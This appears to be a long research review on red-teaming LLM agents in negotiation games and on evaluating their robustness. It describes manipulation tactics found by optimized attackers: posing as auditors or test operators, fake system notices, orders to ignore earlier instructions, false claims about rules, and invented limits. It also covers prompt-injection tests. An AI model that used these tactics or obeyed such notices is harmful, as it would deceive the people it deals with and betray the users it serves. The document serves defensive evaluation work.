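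If this reading is right, GPT-5.2 did worse in the deals it accepted than its average suggests. The attacker's surplus in those games was about $39.10/0.65 \approx 60$, so the attacker took about 90 of the 100 points and GPT-5.2 lost about 20 in each. The margin of error that Wang and colleagues report also fits, since thirteen deals at about 60 and seven refusals would give almost exactly that figure. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have recognized a terrible offer about a third of the time and accepted nearly the worst terms in the other games.

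Wang and colleagues label their intervals as 95% confidence intervals for the attacker's gain, but centre them on the optimized attacker's average. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gain is 44.50 and the interval runs from 65.0 to 65.0. The intervals therefore omit the uncertainty in the original attacker's results. They also reflect only the variation between games with one optimized prompt, and a second search might have found a better or worse prompt. With only 20 games per condition, small differences between defenders could be noise, but a drop from about +20 to −25 is far too large to be explained that way.

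A line of code that rejects any share below 30 would have prevented all of these losses. But the attacker could still have taken almost all of the surplus of 40, leaving the defender with almost nothing instead of 20. The rule is also easy to write only because the game specifies the defender's cost. A shopper's agent usually has no exact figure for what a pair of shoes is worth.

### The other three games

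The optimized attacker also earned more than the original one against every defender in the other games. The table shows the attacker's average surplus before and after the search.

| Defender | Auction | Bilateral trade | Provision-point game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.2 → 29.2 | 29.1 → 60.3 | 14.5 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5 → 20.5 | 25.7 → 48.8 | 21.0 → 45.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.8 → 24.1 | 24.6 → 48.5 | 17.3 → 39.0 |
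| GLM-4.6 | 9.2 → 27.6 | 24.8 → 45.3 | 16.0 → 37.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 4.5 → 27.4 | 19.7 → 40.5 | 19.8 → 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 → 16.8 | 17.9 → 36.8 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

In bilateral trade the two surpluses again add up to 40, so an attacker whose surplus averages more than 40 is buying below the seller's cost. The attacker did this against five of the six defenders. GPT-OSS-120B rented out computing power that cost it 40 for an average of about 20. In the provision-point game, the same model paid the full 100 for a project worth 70 to it, while the attacker paid nothing.

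Failed deals also lower the attacker's average, so an average below 40 does not mean that the defender came out ahead. GPT-5.2 could therefore lose money in the ultimatum game while its attacker averaged 39.10.

The auction works differently because a losing bidder earns zero, never less, so the sign of manipulation is how little the winner pays. Against GPT-OSS-120B the attacker earned 29.15 out of a possible 30, so the defender must usually have bid almost nothing for an item worth 30. The auction also produced the weakest result in the study, a rise of only 6 points in the attacker's average against Qwen3-32B. With 20 games on each side, much of that rise could be due to chance.

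### Fake officials and false limits

Wang and colleagues grouped the optimized attackers' messages by similarity and used a language model to label the groups. They found 21 types across the four games, most of which fit into a few broad families:

- The attacker pretends to be an official, such as an auditor or the operator of a test, and says that the rules require the defender to accept. Sometimes it threatens a penalty for bargaining.
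- It makes false technical claims, for example that the screen shows the two shares the wrong way round, so that a tiny share looks like a large one.
- It opens with an extreme demand and offers a short menu of options close to it.
- It invents a limit on what it can pay, or a deadline.
- It asks for the defender's lowest acceptable price, then bargains towards it.
- In the auction, it suggests that both players bid low, then bids higher than it had implied.

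Some of the types are ordinary negotiation tactics, such as proposing an even split or trading small concessions, because the search kept any tactic that had earned money, manipulative or not.

The researchers emphasize that the attackers did not rely mainly on prompt injection and that many of the messages would look harmless to a security filter. Their list only partly supports this, because about half of the 21 types involve a fake official, a fake system notice or an order to ignore earlier instructions, and a good filter might catch many of those. Requests for a lowest price and invented limits or deadlines are harder to filter because honest buyers use similar words. The list doesn't show how often each type appeared or how much profit it earned.

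The fake test notices may work for a reason specific to language models. Developers often do evaluate models in artificial settings with odd rules, and a model cannot check with the organizers whether a notice is real. A defender could still safely ignore such notices in these games because its original instructions already defined a good result.

### How much did the optimization add?

The study compares an optimized attacker with a single unoptimized one, GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt, which is a much weaker baseline than a library of known tricks. Wang and colleagues conclude that static tests can badly understate how exploitable an agent is, and the evidence from Go and prompt injection makes this plausible. However, they did not test their six defenders against a broad set of written manipulations. A simple one written quickly by hand, such as a fake auditor, might have revealed much of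 the same weakness.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) also suggests that an unoptimized opponent reveals little about a defender. In the study, copies of the same model bargained with each other over cheap groceries. When both sides knew each other's limits, GPT-5.2 got 53% of the available gain as buyer and 46% as seller. When only the seller knew both limits, its share fell to 33%, although in theory the seller should do better. A model that fails to use such an advantage will not put much pressure on a defender.

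Even so, tests against one fixed opponent remain common. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes a test of "adversarial robustness" in which a trained buyer meets a seller with a scripted personality that begs for a quick deal. The buyer scored about 0.70, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4. This shows that the buyer can bargain hard with a desperate seller, but not that it could do so with a seller that had practised against it and stopped begging because begging didn't work.

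Two more comparisons would show what profit feedback contributed in the four games. The researchers could write 60 varied manipulative prompts without any feedback and test the best of them in new games. They could also test the attacker optimized against one defender on the other five. If either did almost as well as the full search, a good fixed library might be enough to expose most of these weaknesses. Feedback helped the attackers in Jain and colleagues' tests, so it probably helps here too, but how much is unknown.

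### Rules learned from lost games

Wang and colleagues also used the attacks to harden the defenders. They selected the most damaging games: auctions in which the attacker earned at least 25, and games of the other three types in which the defender made a loss. They gave the transcripts to the defender's own model, asked it to summarize its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules, and put those rules at the top of the defender's prompt. The model's weights stayed the same, so a developer could do this even with a model it only rents.

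The hardened defenders then faced the same attackers. In the three games where a loss was possible, the defenders' average surplus became positive. In the auction, the attacker no longer earned 25 or more in any game.

The next table gives the defenders' surplus in the ultimatum game. The first column is 40 minus the original attacker's average, which is the most the defender could have averaged before the attack was optimized.

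| Defender | Against original attacker, at most | Against optimized attacker | Hardened, against same optimized attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.5 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.0 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 18.5 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 18.0 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 18.8 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.8 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

The gains of 8 to 32 points are large for a few lines of text, but they recover only about 40% to 70% of what the defenders had lost to the optimized attacker. MiniMax-M2.5 ended up barely better off than if it had refused every offer. Its low average could come from refusing most offers or from accepting many poor deals, and the results don't separate the two.

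Wang and colleagues report no games between the hardened defenders and an ordinary, honest opponent, so nobody can tell whether the rules improved the defenders' judgement or just made them harder to deal with. A rule such as "reject unusual offers" would protect a defender from manipulation, but it would also make the defender less useful.

The intervals for the hardening gains also look too narrow. For Qwen3-32B the interval has zero width, even though that defender's losses before hardening varied from game to game. The improvements are large enough to remain clear with wider intervals, but the paper's extremely small p-values should not be taken literally.

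The more serious limitation is that the main test uses the same attacker that produced the rules. The model had just read transcripts of its own defeats, so it very likely learned something about how to beat that opponent. The simulated runner also did very well against its old attacker after hardening, but it lost to a newly trained one as often as it had before hardening.

Wang and colleagues went further than this, but they report the result in one sentence of their conclusion. They write that preliminary evidence suggests the hardened defenders still do well against re-optimized attackers in most settings, while a minority need more rounds of attack and hardening. They give no scores, don't identify the settings that failed and don't say how long the new attackers searched.

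The remark is encouraging and could well be right, but much depends on what the rules say. A rule against selling below cost would defeat any attack that depends on pushing the defender into a loss, however the attacker words it, while a rule to distrust messages from auditors would help only until the attacker chose a different disguise. Similarly, the advice that Jain and colleagues added to their defenders' prompts helped a lot in some scenarios but not at all in another.

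Repeating the search would take about 60 more prompts for each defender in each game. Reporting both players' surplus and the number of failed deals for all 24 combinations would let readers see which rules still work and whether the defenders still make worthwhile deals.

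## Agents trained to reciprocate

In a one-off sale, an agent can protect itself from a bad offer only by refusing it. If the two parties deal with each other repeatedly, the agent can also make manipulation unprofitable by being generous to a fair opponent and greedy towards a greedy one. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language-model agents to behave this way. When they froze these agents and trained new attackers against them, the attackers learned to cooperate.

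### Why cooperation can be the best response

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Piche and colleagues used, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single round two selfish players both defect and earn 1 each.

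Repeating the game changes this if the defender plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. An attacker that defects once and then goes back to cooperating earns 5 instead of 3, but in the next round it earns 0 instead of 3. If a point in the next round is worth $\delta$ points now, defecting pays only when

$$2 > 3\delta.$$

Piche and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.9, so the attacker would gain 2 and lose 2.7. Over ten rounds, always defecting earns 14 points against tit-for-tat, while always cooperating earns 30. An attacker that can count the rounds earns 32 points by defecting only in the last round, when no punishment can follow.

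### Advantage Alignment

Tit-for-tat is easy to write by hand for the prisoner's dilemma, but much harder to write for a game with free-form messages, where it isn't obvious what counts as defecting. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't find it. When Piche and colleagues let copies of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models train against each other in three such games, all of them ended up greedy. Each copy treated the other as a fixed part of its surroundings, so it never learned that its greed would make the other greedy too.

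Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed for small networks. An agent's advantage in round $t$, written $A_t$, measures how much better things went for it than expected. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if the agent's own advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. Advantage Alignment adds a second term to the update for agent 1:

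$$\Big(A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The gradient on the right is the change to the network's weights, $\theta_1$, that makes the move $a_t$ more likely. The bracket determines the size and sign of that change. Inside the bracket, $A^2_t$ is the other agent's advantage, and the sum measures how well agent 1 has done in earlier rounds. Recent rounds count more because $\gamma$ is below 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term, and $\beta=0$ gives ordinary training.

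The sign of the new term depends on both factors:

| Agent 1's earlier rounds | Move was good for the other agent | Move was bad for the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Went well | More likely | Less likely |
| Went badly | Less likely | More likely |

For example, take the prisoner's dilemma settings, $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Suppose the opponent has just defected, which gave agent 1 an advantage of −2, and agent 1 now makes a generous move that gives the opponent an advantage of +1. Counting only that earlier round, the new term is $0.5\times0.9\times1\times(0.9\times-2)=-0.81$, so training discourages generosity after a defection. If agent 1's advantage in the earlier round had been +2, the term would be +0.81.

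Duque and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that the opponent learns to maximize its own return and chooses actions with higher returns more often. Agent 1 can then influence the opponent by changing which actions bring it higher returns. An earlier method, LOLA, did this by simulating the opponent's next learning step, but its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which is impractical for language models. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update also works by multiplying the two players' advantages.

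They also prove that the new term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium. This keeps good equilibria stable, but mutual defection is an equilibrium too, so the method does not move agents that have fully settled into it.

Training requires the other agent's rewards, although the finished agent does not. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by having the agent estimate its opponent's interests by taking its own and swapping the players' roles. The method requires both players to have the same actions and similar incentives. In small games, an agent trained this way and then frozen led ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected.

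### Trust-and-Split

Piche and colleagues also designed a game in which the players need to talk. Trust-and-Split lasts ten rounds, and in each round the players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, and then both propose at the same time how many coins to keep. If player $i$ asks for $p_i$ coins, it receives

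$$\frac{10\,p_i}{\max(10,\;p_1+p_2)}.$$

Both players then see the hands and proposals, which reveals any lie before the next round. They earn the most together if they tell the truth and give every coin to the player who values it more. That player earns 100 and the other nothing, but the roles change from round to round, so each averages 50. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each and average 27.5.

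### The same attack on two defenders

The attacker, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, has 7 billion parameters and was rewarded only for its own points. As in the profit-driven prompt search, nobody told it to deceive, but here training changed its weights.

The attacker's first opponent was a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. The attacker did badly at first but began exploiting GPT-OSS after about 50 training steps, and the gap kept widening. One of its tactics was to misstate the rules. When it had scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS spent its reasoning on arithmetic, did not consider that the claim might be false, and accepted. The researchers repeated the attack on GPT-5 nano in a single run, which cost about $300 in fees, and the attacker began exploiting it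 after roughly 150 steps.

A larger model is therefore not safe from a smaller one that was trained against it. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a trained buyer with 30 billion parameters also got better deals than models more than ten times its size. But the training software blocked any seller reply with a price below cost, so the buyer could not have learned to persuade a seller to sell at a loss.

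Messages can lower an agent's payoff even when nobody has trained an attacker. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick announce their moves before making them. Some models treated the announcements as binding and others did not, and the resulting payoff gaps lasted all ten rounds.

Piche and colleagues then trained the attacker against a new opponent, a frozen Qwen model trained with Advantage Alignment. In results averaged over eight runs, the attacker failed to gain an advantage and learned to cooperate. In one game they published, the reciprocating agent became greedy after its opponent did and cooperated again once its opponent had.

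They also paired the reciprocating agents with cooperators, which were trained to maximize the two players' combined points, and with greedy agents, which were trained in the ordinary way. The table shows average points per round.

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
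| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocator | Reciprocator | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocator | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Reciprocator | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Greedy agents still earned slightly more than the reciprocators, 30.0 to 26.2, probably because a reciprocator retaliates only after the other agent fails to cooperate. But the greedy agents would have earned more by reciprocating. The defender lost little by being open to cooperation, since a greedy defender would have earned 27.5 against the same opponents, only 1.3 more. The reciprocators weren't simply fair, since they also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators.

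### Reasons for caution

Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, a failure that Piche and colleagues trace to a numerical mismatch that gradually corrupted the models' outputs. Greedy agents are hard to exploit, so these runs mainly lost the gains from cooperation. The method also failed on another model family, Olmo 3. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text, though the researchers had reused their Qwen settings without tuning them.

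All the attackers used the same learning algorithm. Training the reciprocating agent took 48 hours, and each attack on it took about 12 hours on one H100 graphics processor. Each attack on GPT-OSS took 56 hours, though much of the difference between the attack times may be because GPT-OSS is much larger and takes longer to run. A longer search, or one that started from a different model, might find a weakness in the reciprocating agent. Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee and note that even defining one for games like these isn't straightforward.

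Trust-and-Split also gives an attacker little reason to cheat. An attacker that lies so well that the defender never claims a coin earns 100 points with a winning hand and 10 with a losing one. That averages 55, the most the game allows, but honest cooperation already earns 50. Perfect manipulation would therefore gain the attacker 5 points per round, while the defender would lose all 50 of its own. In the table, greedy agents earned less than one point more from cooperators than cooperators earned from each other. Even a mild threat of retaliation can outweigh a gain this small. When a buyer and seller haggle over a price, every dollar the buyer loses goes to the seller, so manipulation should be much harder to deter.

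Retaliation also requires an agent to meet the same opponent again and remember what it did. A seller that can open a new account after each sale, or that expects to see a customer only once, loses no future cooperation by cheating.

When Piche and colleagues only prompted a model to play tit-for-tat, without training it, the model did so fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in Trust-and-Split or in their third game, Split No-Comm. In Split No-Comm, players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages, and each can see how much the other values the items.

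### Past opponents were not enough

During training, each agent played about half its games against earlier versions of itself, which the researchers kept in a buffer. This is a modest form of population training. The researchers removed one part of the method at a time and ran each version three times. The scores are average points per round.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
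|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer of past opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison between games with the same random seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Buffer, but no alignment term ($\beta=0$) | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the alignment term, agents became greedy in every run, even with the buffer. A greedy agent's earlier versions are mostly greedy too, so playing against them probably does little to teach it that cooperation can benefit it. The buffer mattered in Split No-Comm, where agents trained without it also became greedy. Piche and colleagues don't report new attacks on each variant, so the scores show how well the agents learned to cooperate but not which parts of the training are needed for resistance.

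A more varied set of opponents can produce cooperation without the extra term. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, with half of the games against other learning agents and half against fixed strategies chosen at random. The agents learned to cooperate, but when they played only other learning agents, they learned to defect.

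In a less reassuring intermediate experiment, Weis and colleagues trained an agent only against the random strategies, and it learned to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best response. They then froze it and trained a new attacker against it. The attacker learned extortion, making cooperation the defender's best available option while keeping the larger share for itself. Varied training had made the defender good at adapting, but a defender that always plays the best response to its opponent will accept a bad deal if the alternative is worse. A reciprocating agent must sometimes refuse such a deal, even if that lowers its own payoff.

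An agent that keeps updating its weights faces a further risk. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained an attacker to influence how a learning opponent changed over successive games. In their prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners earned 1.00 each per round, while the attacker earned 3.96 and left its opponent with 0.10. The same method can also help both players. In a stag hunt, where both do best by coordinating on the riskier option, it raised both players' earnings from 1.30 to 3.96. All the agents used the same small model, with 2 billion parameters, but the result suggests that retraining an agent on its dealings with customers would not automatically protect it, since customers could influence what it learns.

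### What counts as exploitation?

Outside zero-sum games, the attacker that earns the most points is not always the one that does the most harm, so the ranking of defenders can depend on which of the two they are tested against. The table shows this for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, using total points without discounting.

| Defender | Selfish attacker's best total | Defender's total against selfish attacker | Defender's total against spiteful attacker |
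|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 32 | 27 | 9 |

Against a spiteful attacker, which tries only to minimize the defender's score, always defecting is the best defence, narrowly ahead of tit-for-tat. Against an attacker that tries to earn points for itself, tit-for-tat scores almost three times as much as always defecting. That attacker also scores more against tit-for-tat (32) than against always defecting (10), so its score is not a measure of how badly it has exploited the defender.

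Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, argue for judging an agent by its own outcome against a best response. They compared two kinds of reciprocating agent in the Coin Game, where players on a small grid lose points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Against a scripted opponent that always defects, agents trained with an earlier method, POLA, lost 0.03 points on average and the paper's new agents lost 0.11, so a test with that script alone would have favoured POLA. But an opponent that searched for the best reply to each agent profited by defecting against the POLA agents and cooperated fully with the new ones.

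The new agents trained against a network that approximated the best response to them and against themselves. Without self-play, they became extortionate and did not cooperate with their own copies. Such an agent can do well against a selfish opponent but badly against another agent like itself.

### Attackers that wreck the game

Training an attacker to minimize the defender's score causes another problem when both players share a goal, because the attacker can refuse to play its part. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage, since the attacker acts against its own interest in the original game.

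In a simple version, the defender chooses left or right, and the attacker chooses left, right or stop. Both earn 1 if they choose the same direction, 0 if they choose different directions and −1 if the attacker stops. An attacker that minimizes the score always stops. The defender then gets −1 whatever it chooses, so the attack reveals no weakness and gives the defender nothing to learn from.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore allow only attackers that would be rational with some possible partner. In the notation used earlier, the attacker solves

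$$\min_{\tau}\;u_D(\sigma,\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tau\text{ being a best response to some }\sigma'.$$

Stopping is never a best response, so the constraint rules it out. If the defender always goes left, the attacker can still go right, because that is sensible with a partner that also goes right. The defender then learns to choose each direction half the time, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against any rational partner. In zero-sum games the constraint changes nothing, because the most damaging attack is already a best response to the defender.

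Rational Policy Gradient, their training method, enforces the constraint with an extra agent called a manipulator. The attacker practises mainly with the manipulator and tries only to maximize its own reward. The manipulator learns to play so that the attacker picks up habits that work as badly as possible with the real defender. It does this by calculating how its behaviour will change the attacker's next learning step. The attacker also plays a small share of its games with the defender, so that it doesn't fail simply because the defender is unfamiliar. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator.

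This was tested in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for serving soup. In a cramped kitchen, a defender trained by self-play scored 240 with its usual partner and 4.6 with the rational attacker. The defender had learned a routine in which both cooks move around each other clockwise, while the attacker had learned to go counterclockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way.

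In another game, the players earned a point for collecting coins of the same colour. The plain attacker reduced every defender to zero by collecting no coins, so this test couldn't distinguish good defenders from bad ones. A rational attacker left a self-play defender with 0.96 points, close to its usual 0.98. A second kind of rational attacker, which looked for behaviour that another partner could handle well but the defender could not, reduced the same defender to 0.16. A defender hardened against attackers of the second kind scored 0.85 and 0.84 against the two kinds of rational attacker. This is another case in which a hardened defender withstood new attacks, though the game was very simple.

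The method needs a lot of practice data, and in one group of experiments the manipulators made training about three times slower. Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that the attackers the method produces will be rational.

Even a perfectly enforced constraint would allow a lot of harmful behaviour. Always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma counts as rational, because it is the best response to a partner that always defects. The constraint also doesn't require an attacker to profit from the defender it faces. In Overcooked both cooks share the score, so the attacker also ended up with 4.6, and an attacker seeking gain wouldn't play that way. The attack showed that the defender couldn't work with a reasonable partner whose habits were different. A purchasing agent could have the same weakness with an honest seller, such as one that asks for a delivery address before quoting a price.

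## How to test resistance to adaptive manipulators

Researchers working on image classifiers faced this testing problem years before shopping agents went on sale. These programs label pictures, and an attacker can often make them mislabel one by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, all supposedly robust against an attacker with full access to the classifier. Their attacks broke six completely and a seventh partially.

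Most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to do the most damage. These seven defences made the gradient useless without fixing the classifier's weaknesses, so existing attacks failed and the defences looked strong. One of them resized and padded every picture at random. Its developers' best attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the random changes, and accuracy fell to zero.

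Some researchers argue that testers need to design an adaptive attack for each defence, using knowledge of how it works, and design a new one whenever the developers change the defence.

In 2017 hardly any new defences faced an adaptive attack before publication, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got past all 13 recent defences they tried. Developers had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks and well-known tools, but aimed them at the part each defence depended on. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, so they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

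Language models have since automated some of this work, because they can read a failed attempt and write a new one without using gradients. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play to find weaknesses in its own models. The latest of those models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests. But a language model can fail as an attacker for reasons unrelated to the defender. In *MetaPI* (2026), a GPT model succeeded in only 29% of its attacks because its safety training made it refuse to write injections. A tester who relied on that model would have overestimated the defender's resistance.

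### The procedure

A developer can apply these lessons to an AI agent as follows:

1. State what the attacker may do, know and spend, and what counts as harm.
2. Run the fixed library after every change to the agent, as a regression test, which checks that old problems haven't come back.
3. Add held-out attackers.
4. Freeze the agent and optimize new attackers against it, using several algorithms, random seeds and starting points.
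5. Plot the harm against the attack budget.
6. Repair the agent, then optimize new attackers against the repaired version.
7. Give skilled people the same access and let them try.
8. Check after every change that the agent still does its job for honest users.

The cheap tests come early because an agent that fails them needs repair before anyone pays for optimized attacks.

### Setting the rules

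Narisetty and colleagues observe that people who disagree about how well a defence works often disagree about what the attacker can do. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's weights, attackers who see the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, and attackers who see only the final output. A seller dealing with somebody else's shopping agent usually sees only the output. *AutoDojo* (2026) models an attacker with even less feedback, who learns only whether each attempt worked. This attacker can write text in at least one place the agent will read, submit new versions repeatedly, and may use a leading language model to write them.

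Testers can still give their own attackers more information than this. The extra information can speed up their search, which partly makes up for real attackers having more time.

The rules also affect how to count harm. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks on each picture and counting the most successful one, which suits an attacker who can choose a different attack for every picture. But a seller usually writes one listing for many shoppers, so *AutoDojo* scores each attack across a range of user requests. Suppose one listing overcharges shoppers who want running shoes by $10 but doesn't affect those who want boots, and another listing does the reverse. If half the shoppers want shoes and half want boots, counting the worse listing for each request gives an average loss of $10, but either listing alone gives $5. The $10 figure is right only if the seller can show different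 listings to different shoppers.

In a market, the attacker's goal should usually be its own profit, because an attacker whose only goal is to do harm can achieve it by refusing to sell.

### One attack with 432 settings

A learned attacker has its own settings, such as how fast it learns, and choosing them poorly can make the defender look more robust than it is. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou measured the size of this effect in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (September 2026). They trained simulated robots with six different defences and attacked them by slightly altering what the robots observed, which is more access than a manipulator usually has. Their attacker learns which action to push the robot towards at each moment, then alters the observations to do so.

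The researchers ran this attack with 432 combinations of settings against each defence. They listed the most damaging 5% for each defence, about 22 combinations, and compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the proportion of all distinct entries on two lists that appear on both. The lists had little in common, so settings that were strong against one defence often failed against another. A tester who tunes an attack on one agent and reuses the settings on the next can therefore make the second agent look safer than it is.

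Some of the low overlap could be luck. The same settings can produce a strong attacker in one run and a weak one in another, so the list might change even if the researchers attacked the same defence twice. Testers need many runs whether settings or luck decides which one works.

Andam and colleagues used three kinds of learned attack in their full evaluation, for a total of 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. They also tested whether one of the other attacks needed all its settings. Random samples of up to 56 combinations of settings never produced a stronger attack than the full set, although larger samples came closer to matching it.

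The attacker's starting point matters too. In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that learned to beat an early version of their AlphaZero agent but not versions with at least twice as much training. They suspect it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. They propose starting the attacker from a network that has already learned to predict the results of the defender's games against itself. Practising on weaker versions of the defender first, as the Go attackers did, addresses the same problem.

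### Averaging over the worst attackers

A tester who uses hundreds of attackers has to decide which result to report, and the mean can hide catastrophic failures. Andam and colleagues compared five agents, one of which never failed catastrophically. Both the mean and the median ranked it below an agent that sometimes did.

The worst single result would reveal the failures, but it depends on one attacker, which may have been lucky. Andam and colleagues therefore report the average over the worst attackers as well. This is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Let $n$ attackers leave the defender with scores $u_{(1)} \le u_{(2)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$. The average over the worst share $\alpha$ is

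$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{(i)}, \qquad k = \alpha n.$$

With 400 attackers and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the average of the 20 lowest scores. A small $\alpha$ suits an agent whose rare failures would be serious. The choice of $\alpha$ can change which defence ranks higher. For one walking robot, the researchers' own defence beat an older one when $\alpha$ was 0.02 or less, but the older one did better when $\alpha$ was larger.

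This average is steadier than the single worst score, but it understates what a real attacker can do, because a real attacker keeps its best attack and discards the others. The average also depends on how many ineffective attackers the tester includes. Adding 400 attackers that achieve nothing would double $k$ from 20 to 40 and bring milder attacks into the average, so the defender would look safer without having changed. It makes sense to report both the average and the worst score, and to run the most successful attacker again in new trials to see how much of its success was luck.

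### When every attack fails

If an attacker succeeds with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ for which this chance is 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an attack never succeeds in 20 trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 14%. If it never succeeds in 300, the bound is about 1%. A tester who runs only 20 trials could therefore miss an attack that works one time in ten.

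The bound applies only to the attacker tested. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited the public to email an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 and get it to reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. If the emails were independent trials from one kind of attacker, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.05%.

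But the trials weren't independent. The assistant initially read emails in batches, and obvious attacks early in a batch made it more suspicious of the rest, so Irarrázaval switched to a fresh context for each email. The assistant also had instructions not to reply, so attackers got very little feedback to adapt to. Willison (2026) points out that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

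Even a very low success rate per attempt can be dangerous if a manipulator can easily make many attempts. At 0.05% per attempt, a seller who tried 10,000 times would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Testing the same attacker in more games doesn't show what another training run would produce. If a tester trains 12 attackers from different random seeds and they all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that a new one succeeds is 22%. Running thousands of games with each attacker doesn't lower that bound, because the tester still has only 12 examples of what training can produce.

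An attack can also fail because something is wrong with the attack. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs for image classifiers, most of which carry over to agents:

- A bigger budget doesn't lead to more harm.
- An attacker with more information does worse than one with less.
- Random attempts succeed where optimized ones fail.
- The attack still fails after the tester removes its limits, for example by letting it rewrite the agent's own instructions.

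### Budgets, people and usefulness

A single success rate is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can try again. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A developer therefore needs to measure how the success rate changes with the number of attempts in each setting where the agent will work.

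Repeating an attack unchanged can also make it succeed, because a language model's output varies. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried each of five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. CAISI also recommends reporting each attack separately, because sending a harmless email to a stranger and sending out the user's private files both count as one success, but the second does far more damage.

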